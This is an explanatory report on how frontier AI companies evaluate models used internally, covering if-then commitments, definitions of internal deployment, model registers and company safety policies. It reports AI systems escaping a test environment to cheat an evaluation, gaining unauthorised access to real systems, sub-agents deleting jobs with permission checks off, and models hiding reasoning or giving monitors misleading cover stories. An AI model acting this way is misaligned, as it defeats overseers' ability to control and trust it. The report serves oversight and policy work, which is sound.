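# Evaluation coverage of AI models used inside the companies that build them

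## What evaluation coverage is, and why internal models can fall outside it

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other companies that build the most capable AI models run capability evaluations, which test models for abilities that could do great harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. These companies have also published frontier safety policies, which set capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability fixed in advance) and commit the company to stronger safeguards once a model reaches one. Safeguards include content filters, limits on who may use a model, monitoring, and protection of the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy.

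Evaluation coverage is the extent to which the models in use, their variants and their uses have a current evaluation for each relevant risk. A company planning a public release has a deadline for testing the model, and it usually publishes the results in a system card, a document about one model's evaluations and safeguards. Internal use has no such deadline. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before outsiders could use it, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from Apollo Research, an outside group that evaluates AI models. Some systems are never released. Meta, for example, used TestGen-LLM, which generates code, only on its own Facebook and Instagram platforms.

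### From a test result to a safeguard

Many of the rules in frontier safety policies are if-then commitments, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as protocols that trigger specific responses when a model reaches a predefined threshold. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a think-tank primer on the idea, works through an example about chemical and biological weapons. It runs roughly like this:

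1. The company picks the capability that matters. In the example, a model crosses the threshold if it can advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.
2. Evaluators test the model. They cannot run the ideal experiment, in which novices try to build the weapon with the model's help, so they set easier tasks, such as questions in biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on the easy task probably cannot manage the hard one. This inference holds only if the evaluators have worked at elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do, because a different prompt, further training or extra tools might reveal an ability that a casual test missed.
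3. The company compares the result with the threshold and leaves a buffer. It acts when the results suggest that the capability is near, without waiting for proof that it has arrived.
4. The company applies the safeguards. It may deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the dangerous advice, and it may store the weights only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to get them. If it cannot do both, it should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

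The storage condition applies from the day the weights exist, whether or not the company releases the model, so the original idea isn't limited to products. But companies have often tied the "then" to release. Amazon's framework, for example, bars *public* deployment of a model over the threshold until mitigations are in place.

The second gap is that the "if" condition concerns what a model can do, but it takes effect only when somebody measures this. Suppose a company trains two models that are equally good at planning attacks on computer networks. Evaluators test one before launch and find it over the threshold, so the company restricts access and strengthens the security of its storage. The other is a research version for the company's own engineers, and nobody schedules a test. It stays under ordinary security and access rules, although it has the same abilities and nobody at the company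 has ignored a warning. Without an evaluation, even a far more capable model would not trigger the extra protections.

A company could reverse the rule and treat every untested model as over the threshold until a test shows otherwise. That would close the gap, but the company would have to apply difficult and costly safeguards to many harmless models, at least for a while. According to the Carnegie Endowment, much of the appeal of if-then commitments is that they avoid burdening harmless models in this way.

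### What counts as internal deployment

Internal deployment means using a model for real work within the company that built it. It differs from training, in which the company is still adjusting the weights, and from testing, in which people run the model to find out what it does. External deployment means making the model available to anyone outside the company, including selected partners.

Researchers define internal deployment slightly differently. Stix and colleagues count a system as internally deployed when it is available *exclusively* to the organisation that developed it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, keep that condition and distinguish deployed systems, which already perform tasks and generate value, from tools in development, which are not yet operational. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) collects other definitions, ranging from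 Meta's own, which covers models available only to its personnel, to one that allows access by a few outside experts.

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) reasonably object to the word "exclusively". A company can sell a model to the public and also have it write training code, generate training data or help evaluate the next model. Under the exclusive definition, that model stops counting as internally deployed on the day it is released, even though the company's own copy may have far more access than any customer's. Charnock and colleagues instead count a model if it does "privileged tasks", meaning tasks that materially shape the developer's research, development or infrastructure. Their definition is narrower in another way, since it leaves out a model that only drafts emails. For evaluation coverage, it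 is sensible to keep the broad idea of real work and drop the exclusivity. "Internal" then describes where and how a model is used, and "unreleased" means that outsiders can't get it, so a model can be either, both or neither.

In practice, testing and use also overlap. Stix and colleagues give the example of "dogfooding", in which staff use an early system for their own work while the company learns its strengths and faults. A workable rule of thumb is that a model is deployed if anyone relies on its output. For example, a model is deployed if an engineer merges code it wrote into the company's codebase, even if the project plan describes this as testing.

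### Four questions about coverage

A company's evaluation coverage depends on which models it has evaluated, for which uses, against which risks, and how recently.

It is hard to say which models an evaluation covers because one training project produces many. Checkpoints are versions saved at different points in training. Helpful-only models comply even with harmful requests because the company left out the training to refuse them. Teams may also fine-tune a model, or train it further for their own purposes. Stix and colleagues relay a warning that these derivatives are difficult to track and that other employees may reuse them without checking. Testing the version that refuses dangerous requests gives little idea of how much help a researcher could get from a helpful-only version.

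A model's uses matter because two systems built from the same model can have substantially different risk profiles, as Kwon and Casper conclude. They contrast a customer chatbot, which cannot run code on the company's servers, with an internal research system that may read private code, change experimental code and launch training runs.

A result in one risk domain does not carry over to another. A model that is no help to someone trying to poison people may be very good at attacking networks. Tests designed around customers can also easily leave out risks that matter more in internal use. Stix and colleagues recommend evaluating systems before internal use for scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developers did not intend.

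Internal models can also change after they are evaluated. Public products have versions, partly because customers want them to stay the same from week to week. Kwon and Casper argue that internal systems lack this pressure, so a company can keep fine-tuning them and connecting them to other systems with no obvious point at which to stop and test again. Small adjustments can add up to a material change, meaning one large enough to make the last evaluation unreliable, without anyone deciding to make it.

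Evaluations can cover a model in one respect but not in others. Suppose evaluators test a model in March, as a chatbot, for help with biological weapons. In May, after further training, engineers connect it to the computers on which the company trains its next model. The company can truthfully say that it has evaluated the model, but it has not evaluated the new use or the risk of sabotage that comes with it, and its biology result predates the extra training.

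### Why a test before release comes too late

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published by the outside evaluator METR in January 2025, argues that AI models pose three dangers before they are released. It starts from the long history of pre-release testing in other industries. Carmakers run crash tests and drug companies run clinical trials because the main danger is to customers, who encounter the product only once it is on sale. The same schedule would be enough for AI if most of the harm came from malicious customers or mass adoption.

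One risk is theft, since someone who steals the weights can misuse the model without waiting for a launch. METR adds in a footnote that training is much harder to undo than deployment. A company can withdraw a model from the public or tell its own staff to stop using it, which ends the risks from those uses, but the weights can still be stolen even if nobody trains the model any further.

Employees might also misuse a powerful model for ideological or practical reasons, and testing the model after they already have access cannot prevent this. METR adds that most people would probably not want a handful of individuals to decide in secret how to use such systems.

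The last is the model's own conduct. A model that acts with some autonomy might pursue goals nobody intended. For example, METR says such a model might sabotage further AI research, copy its own weights off company hardware, or persuade or coerce people into supporting it. METR thinks this could happen even during training.

METR concluded that companies should, at a minimum, test models for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It also asked them to forecast the abilities of future models, secure weights earlier, monitor internal use, and be more open about unreleased models. It still wanted them to test before release, which it called likely necessary but insufficient. Testing before widespread internal use addresses insider misuse best. Theft and early misbehaviour also call for forecasting and earlier security, because by the time a company is ready to give a model to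 its whole staff, the weights have existed for a while and the model may already have acted in training. METR cited no incidents. Its argument about the order of events is hard to fault, but it did not try to settle how likely each danger was in 2025.

### How internal systems differ from public ones

In Apollo Research's April 2025 primer, Stix and colleagues give reasons to doubt that the model used inside a company is simply the public product a few months early. If it were, a test at release would describe it correctly, though late. They look at the system itself, who can access it, and what it does.

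A company can use a model internally before adding refusal training, filters or usage limits. Safeguards often make a model less useful, so staff have a reason to want weaker ones, and the company has much less commercial reason to polish a model that only staff use. The internal system may also have broader permissions than a public one. Stix and colleagues sort these possible permissions into reading (the company's code, or details of its security and oversight), writing (the code for future models) and executing (putting its changes into effect without a person's approval). In the extreme case, a system could alter the mechanisms used to oversee it or its successor.

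An internal model might be available to the whole company, to selected teams, or to a few people at the top. Narrow access means fewer people can misuse the model, but also that fewer could notice misuse. Employees may be able to rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every request, and could use it to tell the model to serve their own interests. Other AI systems may also use the model, and may be its only users.

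Internal models can answer an employee's questions, take over part of a task, or act as a "virtual worker" that makes decisions on a whole project. Stix and colleagues worry most about the automation of AI research, because a model with hidden faults could then shape later models.

Stix and colleagues acknowledge that in 2025 they were largely speculating, because companies had published so little. They found no public evidence about what permissions internal systems had. Charnock and colleagues have since quoted Anthropic as saying that its Mythos Preview model was "widely used internally" late in its development, and OpenAI as saying that its researchers used Codex, its coding system, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. Both statements fit the primer's description of privileged work, but they don't show that safeguards were missing. Anthropic set aside a 24-hour window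 to stress-test Mythos Preview's alignment before opening the model to wide internal use.

### Known users, and tests that require running the model

A company has decent reasons to worry less about its staff than about the public. Kwon and Casper give the main one, which is that the company controls the environment and the users are employees rather than anonymous strangers, so it can accept weaker safeguards in exchange for better performance. An employer knows who has access and can log what they do. Some research also goes better with a model that never refuses.

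This helps quite a lot against misuse, because named employees are easier to monitor than people who sign up publicly, though METR's insider is by definition one of those employees. It helps much less against theft, since a thief need not be a user. Where a model acts by itself, supervision helps only if people can keep up with it. Stix and colleagues noted that engineers usually reviewed AI-written code, and they expected the volume of that code to outpace the reviewers.

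A more awkward objection is that evaluating a model means running it, so it would make no sense to demand evaluation before any internal running. METR did not ask for that, and the distinction between testing and deployment answers most of the objection, because evaluators can run a model under restrictions while everyone else waits. But evaluators have to choose those restrictions before they have the result that would tell them how strict to be, and they can guess wrong. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, OpenAI has acknowledged that two of its models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. For a new model's first run, there is no earlier result to which a company can apply an if-then rule, so it has to rely on forecasts from earlier models and a generous margin.

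### Models that may never come out

Gaps in evaluation coverage matter more if internal models are far ahead of public ones or may never be released, and reporting from November 2026 suggests both. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news site Axios, draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said that both companies have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that these models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. They also described a debate about whether to reserve future frontier models for internal deployment instead of releasing them, and said that some insiders want to stop training new models altogether.

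These claims come from people with a view in a live dispute, and "far more powerful" is not a measurement. Mills points to some visible signs of the gap. A mathematician at Anthropic, working with a research version of Claude that the public cannot use, presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. An unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. On the record, Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and OpenAI said that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

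Stix and colleagues predicted in 2025 that companies might hold back their best systems to keep rivals from using them. Mills reports that companies do so because they fear the models themselves. This motive is worse for coverage because, if a company ties its evaluations to release, a model it considers too dangerous to release never has to be evaluated, and staff may go on using it for years.

Mills's sources also weaken the argument from supervision. They said that the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning entirely, or produced a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If so, an employee who reads what such a model writes about its own work may learn less than the company assumes. Still, somebody must have tested the models for the sources to be able to describe these faults. It is much less clear whether those tests covered the work that staff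 were already giving the models, or whether anyone would repeat them once release was ruled out.

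## Listing every model and every use that needs a decision

A company can't decide whether to test a model that nobody there has written down. Evaluation coverage therefore starts with a model register, a list of the models a company runs and the things it runs them for. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which came out in February, ends with a public version of such a list. (A risk report is a periodic assessment of the risk from all of a company's models together.)

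The list has eight rows: three for single commercial models and five for categories, including older models, fine-tuned models, and models that run only inside Anthropic. For each row, Anthropic notes where the models run, how people use them, how capable they are, and what it knows about whether they have dangerous unintended goals. In two rows, the entry in the last column is "Not evaluated".

Anthropic explains that it used categories because many of these models are too weak, or too little used, to pose much risk whatever their goals are. This is reasonable in a public document, but the company's own records need more detail. In one row, Anthropic asserts that no internal-only model is more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, then its best public model, and checking this requires going through the internal models one by one. The claim also went out of date quickly. METR's *Updated Review of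 "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that the February analysis does not apply to the stronger Claude Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi on the company's August edition, says that by July Anthropic had an internal-only model, which it calls Model 2, that was "somewhat more capable" than the later Mythos 5.

### One record for the weights, another for each use

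A register has to list more than a model's weights, because nobody uses the weights alone. Stix and colleagues use "AI system" to mean the model plus the settings around it, such as prompts and searchable databases, because these strongly affect what it can do. The register also has to include the filters on the model's inputs and outputs, the tools it can use, and its permissions.

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, show why it should record both. They have the same weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair. Fable 5 is on general release, with classifiers that look for dangerous requests in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. When the classifiers detect a cybersecurity task, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic lifts the relevant safeguards for Mythos 5 and offers it only to a few vetted partners. On tests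 of skills such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw), Mythos 5 scored much higher than Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.8 was answering most of those tasks.

If Anthropic listed only products, the list would show Mythos 5 as very good at cyberattacks and Fable 5 as not. Someone in charge of security might then protect Fable 5's weights less carefully, although a thief who took them without the classifiers would have Mythos 5. Listing only weights would avoid that mistake but wouldn't show who was getting the model without its classifiers. The safeguards can also change while the weights stay the same. Two days after publishing the system card, Anthropic noted that it had changed how one of Fable 5's safeguards behaved.

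A register needs two linked kinds of record. A model record describes one set of weights, and a use record describes one setup of those weights for a particular purpose, including the tools, instructions, filters and permissions. Tests of raw ability belong in the model record, and tests of whether the filters work belong in the use record.

Each entry has to describe the model's safeguards exactly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" in one place and "no safeguards" in another. Both could be true, because evaluators may run the model without safeguards while vetted biologists get it with only the biology filters relaxed. Mythos 5.1 also powers Claude Security, a code-scanning product that every enterprise customer can use. A reader could not tell from an entry reading "Mythos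 5.1, reduced safeguards" which of these arrangements a test result applied to.

### Models that are easy to leave out

Checkpoints are easy to miss because staff tend to think of them all as the same model. For its February risk report, Anthropic surveyed 16 technical staff about whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace a junior researcher, and noted that some of their experience came from versions other than the final checkpoint. A company may save many checkpoints that nobody runs, so filling in a form for each would waste time. It makes more sense for the training software to log every checkpoint automatically, and for staff to complete the record when somebody first loads one for anything beyond the training run's own measurements.

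Helpful-only models are built mainly for testing, but they can also do production work. Anthropic makes one for each of its production models, mainly to test for dangerous knowledge in fields such as biology, where the ordinary model would refuse. It also uses these models to write training data for its classifiers and to play knowledgeable users in automated audits. Anthropic's assessment of one variant found it much more permissive than usual when judging whether other models had been too cooperative with harmful requests. Anthropic doesn't generally use it for such grading, but another team that borrowed it could easily end up with a lenient grader. Anthropic also names this variant inconsistently, introducing it as a version of Opus 4.5 but heading the assessment "Claude Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals". This is probably a slip, and a unique identifier for each set of weights would prevent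 it.

Companies often rely on what they know about the parent model when they assess a fine-tuned one. Anthropic describes the capabilities of its miscellaneous fine-tuned models as "presumably similar to underlying base models". This is plausible for knowledge and skill if the extra training was light, but it is a less safe assumption for behaviour. Claude Gov, a version of Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic lightly fine-tuned to refuse less in classified government work, cooperated with apparent misuse significantly more often than its parent, sometimes in ways that Anthropic had not intended. It barely differed from its parent on measures of deception and sabotage. A company can therefore use a parent's results, but it should record which ones it is using and why.

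A distilled model has two parent models, because engineers start from one model's weights and train them on another model's output. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, reports for example that Anthropic fine-tuned base models on transcripts from its production systems to test how well it could stop outsiders from copying its models. The defences clearly reduced the improvement on coding and cyberattack tests, which implies that copies trained without them improved more. Anyone who looked up only the starting weights of such a copy would underestimate what it can do.

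Anthropic told Axios that it also routinely trains and evaluates "many different exploratory versions" of its models that it does not intend to release, including Model 2 (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). These models can be unusually strong in one area. thezvi reports that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on a general capability index, or about a month of progress, but scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. A company that sorted its models by general ability would class Model 2 as a small improvement and might miss its strength in research.

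Models that generate training data or grade other models are often small, and employees might never talk to them. Stix and colleagues think that small, specialised systems mostly pose less risk, but they make an exception for models that monitor other models. Anthropic described such a monitoring system in February. Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed a sample of the coding work that staff did with AI and flagged about 10,000 items a week. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then removed common false alarms and summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 without the Sonnet 4.5 filter, and Opus 4.5 caught 91% of the staged attacks in the largest trial. Sonnet 4.5 has a system card, so a list of models alone would show it as evaluated. The list would also have to record this use to show that nobody had tested how many real alarms the filter removed.

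### Uses that are easy to leave out

"Employee coding" covers too many uses to be a single entry. Anthropic said that Opus 4.6 was doing work across research, model training, security and safeguards, both with and without human operators. Asking a model for help with a web page is much less risky than having it edit the software that protects the model weights. It is better to divide coding by what the model can change than by which department is using it.

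Autonomous research agents are harder to list because they can start other agents. According to the same commentary, an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company was not logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Because of old instructions that nobody had removed, the agent started sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. A register would not have stopped the deletion, but if the entry had to list every agent the first one could start and the permissions each would have, somebody would have had a reason to read those old instructions.

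Contractors who rate a model's answers are users too, even though their ratings are used to train the model, and there can be many of them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts the number of contractors with access to Anthropic's feedback platforms at about 50,000.

Safety testing also needs its own entries in the register, particularly where another organisation runs the tests. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that evaluators were deliberately running the models without cyber safeguards, and that an error had left an outside firm's test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased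 models in this way. To enforce them, it has to know which models each partner has and which filters are off. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Casar asked Anthropic what period, models and types of evaluation its review of 141,006 test runs had covered. A company could answer much of that from a good register.

Automated pipelines may have no human user. One program may send text to a model for scoring while another trains on the scores. Staff surveys will not find these uses, so the company has to start from the accounts and access keys that its software uses. Even then, it can be hard to tell where one system ends. Kwon and Casper reach this conclusion about internal set-ups in which one AI system decides which others to call on, and about systems that can modify the code the others depend on. The company can open one record for anything that has its own access key,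 and list there the other systems it can call or change. This will split some systems awkwardly, but it will cover everything that has its own access.

### What to write down

Each record should cover the following:

- **Origin:** the training run or team that produced the weights.
- **Parent model:** the weights it started from, and the teacher if it is distilled.
- **Date of first use:** the first day anyone ran it for this purpose, including in a pilot.
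- **Users:** employees, contractors, outside partners and other AI systems.
- **Tools and permissions:** what the model can read, change or start without a person's approval.
- **Last evaluation:** the date, the exact version, the risks covered, and whether the tools and safeguards were on.
- **Safeguards in force:** each filter, access limit and monitor by name.
- **Named owner:** one person who has to decide what happens next.

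The owner might decide to test the model, rely on an earlier result for stated reasons, restrict the use, or end it. Listing only a team as the owner is not enough, because teams merge, people move, and everyone can assume that a colleague has made the decision.

A fictional company trains a model called Heron. The company saves checkpoint 7 on 2 March and finishes training on 30 March. By the end of April, its register includes four uses.

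| | Coding assistant | Research agent | Hazard testing | Answer grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Heron final | Heron checkpoint 7 | Heron helpful-only | Heron Mini |
| Origin | Main training run | Main training run | Safety team | Data team |
| Parent | Checkpoint 7 | None | Checkpoint 7 | Started from Wren Mini, an older model; teacher was Heron helpful-only |
| First use | 6 April | 9 March | 16 March | 20 April |
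| Users | 400 engineers | One researcher, plus agents that it starts | Six evaluators | None; a training pipeline calls it |
| Tools and permissions | Edits code; a person approves changes | Runs code and launches training runs | None | None, but its scores go straight into training |
| Last evaluation | 1 April, all risks, without tools | None | 25 March, biology and cyberattack | None |
| Safeguards | Refusal training, logging | Logging | Sealed machine, access list | None |
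| Owner | Head of developer tools | The researcher | Head of testing | Blank |

When Heron was tested on 1 April, the research agent had already been running for more than three weeks on a version that nobody had tested, and it could launch training runs. Most people at the company would still say that Heron had been evaluated, because they would be thinking of the 1 April tests. The agent's owner has to stop it or get it tested. The head of developer tools has the smaller problem that engineers are using Heron with tools but it was tested without them, so somebody has to judge whether the results still apply.

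The answer grader may deserve attention soonest, even though it has no users or tools. It learned from a model trained never to refuse, so it may score harmful answers too highly, and its scores are shaping the company's next model. It also has no owner to make the decision, so the company has to appoint one before it can do anything else.

In May the researcher changes one line in a settings file to run the agent on Heron final. The users, tools and purpose stay the same, but the change needs a new use record because the weights are different. The company keeps the old record so that it can tell which model the agent was running on if somebody later finds a fault in its April work.

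### Where testing ends and use begins

The test for whether a use needs a decision should not depend on what staff call their project. The researcher might object that the agent is only an experiment, which is fair in some cases because evaluators have to run a model to test it. But people can also call months of ordinary work an experiment, and where a law exempts research, that label may affect the company's legal duties.

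Reliance on the model's output is still the best starting point, and it covers a model that grades answers as well as a coding assistant. But evaluators also rely on outputs, so reliance alone doesn't separate use from evaluation. When Anthropic's helpful-only model writes training data for classifiers, it helps build a safeguard, and the result goes into a real product. Pilots mix use and evaluation even more. The Mythos 5.1 system card bases part of its alignment assessment on monitoring of Anthropic's own internal deployment, which caught rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. A pilot like this should count as use because the model is doing real work, whether or not anyone is also monitoring it.

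The number of users is much easier to check. A company can use it to notice when a trial has spread from one team to the whole staff, or to notice use by 50,000 contractors. But ranking by user count would put Heron's research agent, which has one human user, below a lunch-menu chatbot, and would miss the answer grader completely. The count is useful for deciding which entries to look at first, but it is a poor way to decide whether something is deployed.

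Access to real systems works better for agents, because it reflects the damage they could do. It has to mean what the model can actually reach, since the evaluators in Anthropic's three incidents believed they were running closed tests. Some evaluations also give real access deliberately, as the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, did in July 2026 when it gave models internet access for a cybersecurity challenge. Models acted against real targets online in ten of the 122 runs, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. The people affected had not agreed to take part, so a company should want the same approval for such an evaluation as for a deployment. Judging by access overlooks models that only produce text, such as Heron's answer grader, which changes the next model every day even though it can't act on any system directly.

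Duration is the crudest of these measures, because a model can do serious harm in an afternoon and a careful evaluation can run for months in an isolated environment. A time limit is still useful, because there is rarely a clear sign that a trial has become routine work. If each testing entry expires after, say, 30 days, someone has to renew it and explain what the team is still trying to find out.

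A workable rule is to count something as in use if any person or system relies on its output for real work, or if it can change anything outside a sealed test environment. Everything else can count as testing until its time limit runs out, but it still goes in the register. Under this rule, Heron's research agent was in use from 9 March because it could launch training runs on the company's own machines, even though the researcher honestly believed it was an experiment.

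## Which internal models the companies' own policies cover

A model register lists the models a company is running. The company's frontier safety policy sets out which of those models it has promised to assess, and for which risks. Companies differ greatly in what they promise about models that outsiders can't use.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was apparently still the latest version at the end of November. OpenAI began rewriting its policy in August but apparently had not published the new version by mid-November, so version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* remains in force. For Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the clauses in the table come from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison METR updated that December. Any of the three companies may have changed its policy since.

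| Policy | What brings in an internal model | Risks | Who decides | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Anthropic determines that its risks significantly exceed those already reported | High-stakes misalignment; automated research | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report | In the next report (every three to six months), or within 30 days of the determination |
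| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Reaching the Critical threshold; security controls start at High | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group | During development |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Reaching a Critical Capability Level; the definition does not mention release | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; harmful manipulation; AI research; misalignment | The definition names nobody | The definition sets no date |
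| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | Reaching the critical risk threshold, if Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological | The clause names nobody | Meta stops development at that point |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | The threshold clause has no separate trigger for internal use | Malicious use; loss of control | The clause names nobody | METR counts no evaluation timetable |

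Google DeepMind's list of risks is the broadest. The company defines its thresholds by what a model can do, so an internal model can reach one as easily as a public model can. But the definition doesn't require anyone to test whether an internal model has reached a threshold.

Meta's clause applies before release, since it covers stopping development. However, both of its categories concern outsiders who misuse a model. An internal research agent that quietly corrupted its successor's training would probably fit neither category, although this is one of the main reasons to worry about internal use.

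xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", which is barely a commitment. Of the twelve policies METR compared, it counted nine that specify when or how often to run evaluations and eight with conditions for halting development. xAI's is in neither group. It does have conditions for halting deployment, so its clearest promise starts to bind at about the point where internal use has already been going on for some time.

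### What the companies told a survey

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, has asked them about internal deployment. In its *Indicator Survey Responses* (July 2025), one company answered that outsiders had finished their safety tests only after broad internal deployment. Another said that broad internal deployment had come after outside tests for cyberattack, scheming and situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it).

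The Future of Life Institute put the same questions to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai. The answers on timing again differed, and this time one company said all its outside tests had come before broad internal deployment. The institute also asked how much safety testing each company required before such a deployment. One had no formal requirements, while another required the same risk management effort as for an external deployment.

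Two companies gave access to helpful-only models only to staff with a legitimate research need, and only for a limited time. One company logged all inputs and outputs from internal use and kept them for at least 30 days. One company applied filters against misuse. No company selected the options for analysing every internal interaction for abnormal activity or for live monitoring of suspicious outputs, although one wrote that its approach was "nuanced" and varied with the product and the type of harm.

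These are self-reported answers to multiple-choice questions, and a company that does very little for external deployments could truthfully say it does the same for internal ones. The survey is less useful as evidence of good practice than as evidence that, as late as 2025, leading developers disagreed about whether internal deployment needed any formal rule.

### OpenAI's line at Critical

OpenAI answered the question about required testing by pointing to its Preparedness Framework. The company believes a model needs additional safeguards during development if the model reaches the Critical threshold or OpenAI forecasts that it will, whether or not anyone outside the company ever uses it. In its answer, OpenAI named no requirement for internal deployment below that level.

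OpenAI's High threshold for biology covers a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. The Critical threshold requires much more, such as enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimised the risks, and to have appropriate security controls while developing one. Those controls address theft but do much less about an employee who asks the model for help, so the safeguards on an internal-only High model depend heavily on whether OpenAI counts use by its own staff as deployment.

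OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company was only then rewriting the framework, and that its new monitoring required about 20% extra computing.

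OpenAI has since described stricter practices but has apparently not put them into a new framework. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts). OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate stages for research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. For internal deployment, the company tests the model's alignment and closely monitors its behaviour.

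The process described in OpenAI's blog post is a real improvement on the company's answer to the survey, because internal deployment now has its own stage and checks. But the post describes current practice, which OpenAI can stop without amending anything. OpenAI's separate document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, depends on the computing thresholds in the relevant laws. A lasting commitment on internal models would therefore have to go in the new version of the Preparedness Framework, which does not depend on those thresholds.

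### Anthropic's old triggers

Anthropic used to decide which models needed a full assessment by using a numerical threshold and a fixed schedule. Its original 2023 policy required evaluations every three months. In its published history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round three days late. It explains that it then lengthened the interval to six months because staff had been rushing evaluations to meet the deadline, which weakened elicitation.

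By the time of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model needed a comprehensive assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had one. Either of two conditions was enough:

- The model was ahead by a factor of four or more in effective compute, on automated tests in areas relevant to the risks.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements in elicitation had accumulated.

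Effective compute combines the amount of computing used in training with improvements in method. A model trained with twice the computing and a method that gets twice as much out of each unit has 2 × 2 = 4 times the effective compute. Anthropic compared each model with the last one it had fully assessed, so small increases accumulated. If each new model had 1.5 times the effective compute of its predecessor, the third after an assessment would reach 1.5³ ≈ 3.4 times the assessed model's level and stay under the limit. The fourth would reach about 5.1 times and need the assessment.

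Neither condition depended on release, so an internal model could trigger an assessment on the same terms as a public one. Anthropic aimed to finish each assessment within about a month. It promised to treat a model as having crossed a capability threshold if it could not show that the model was safely below that threshold.

The factor of four and the six-month limit were less reliable than they look. Anthropic called the measurement of effective compute an open research question and said it might replace the measure. It had no way to measure improvements made after the main training, which can be large, so it used calendar time for them. If engineers spent two months training an existing model intensively on research tasks, the model could become far better at those tasks without coming near a factor of four on the combined tests, and the six-month limit would still be four months away.

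### What version 3.4 covers instead

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, introduced periodic risk reports. Under version 3.4, the fourth amendment since then, each report covers every public model in use on a "coverage date", which can be up to 30 days before publication. It covers an internal model only if Anthropic has determined by publication that the model could pose significantly greater risks from high-stakes misalignment or automated research than models in an earlier report.

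High-stakes misalignment here means that an AI system with extensive access to important assets might carry out sabotage, whether or not anyone intended it to, that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The risk from automated research is that AI could speed up its own development so much that other dangers arrive very quickly.

The old rule required Anthropic to test a model once it passed the factor-of-four threshold, whereas the clause in version 3.4 determines whether Anthropic has to report on a model publicly. Anthropic still promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk, including through evaluations, but the policy no longer sets a numerical threshold at which that work must start.

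Anthropic also does not define "significantly". The clause uses the phrase "we have determined" without specifying who decides. Other parts of the policy do assign decisions to particular people. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, makes judgement calls on how to interpret it, and that officer and the chief executive give final approval to each report.

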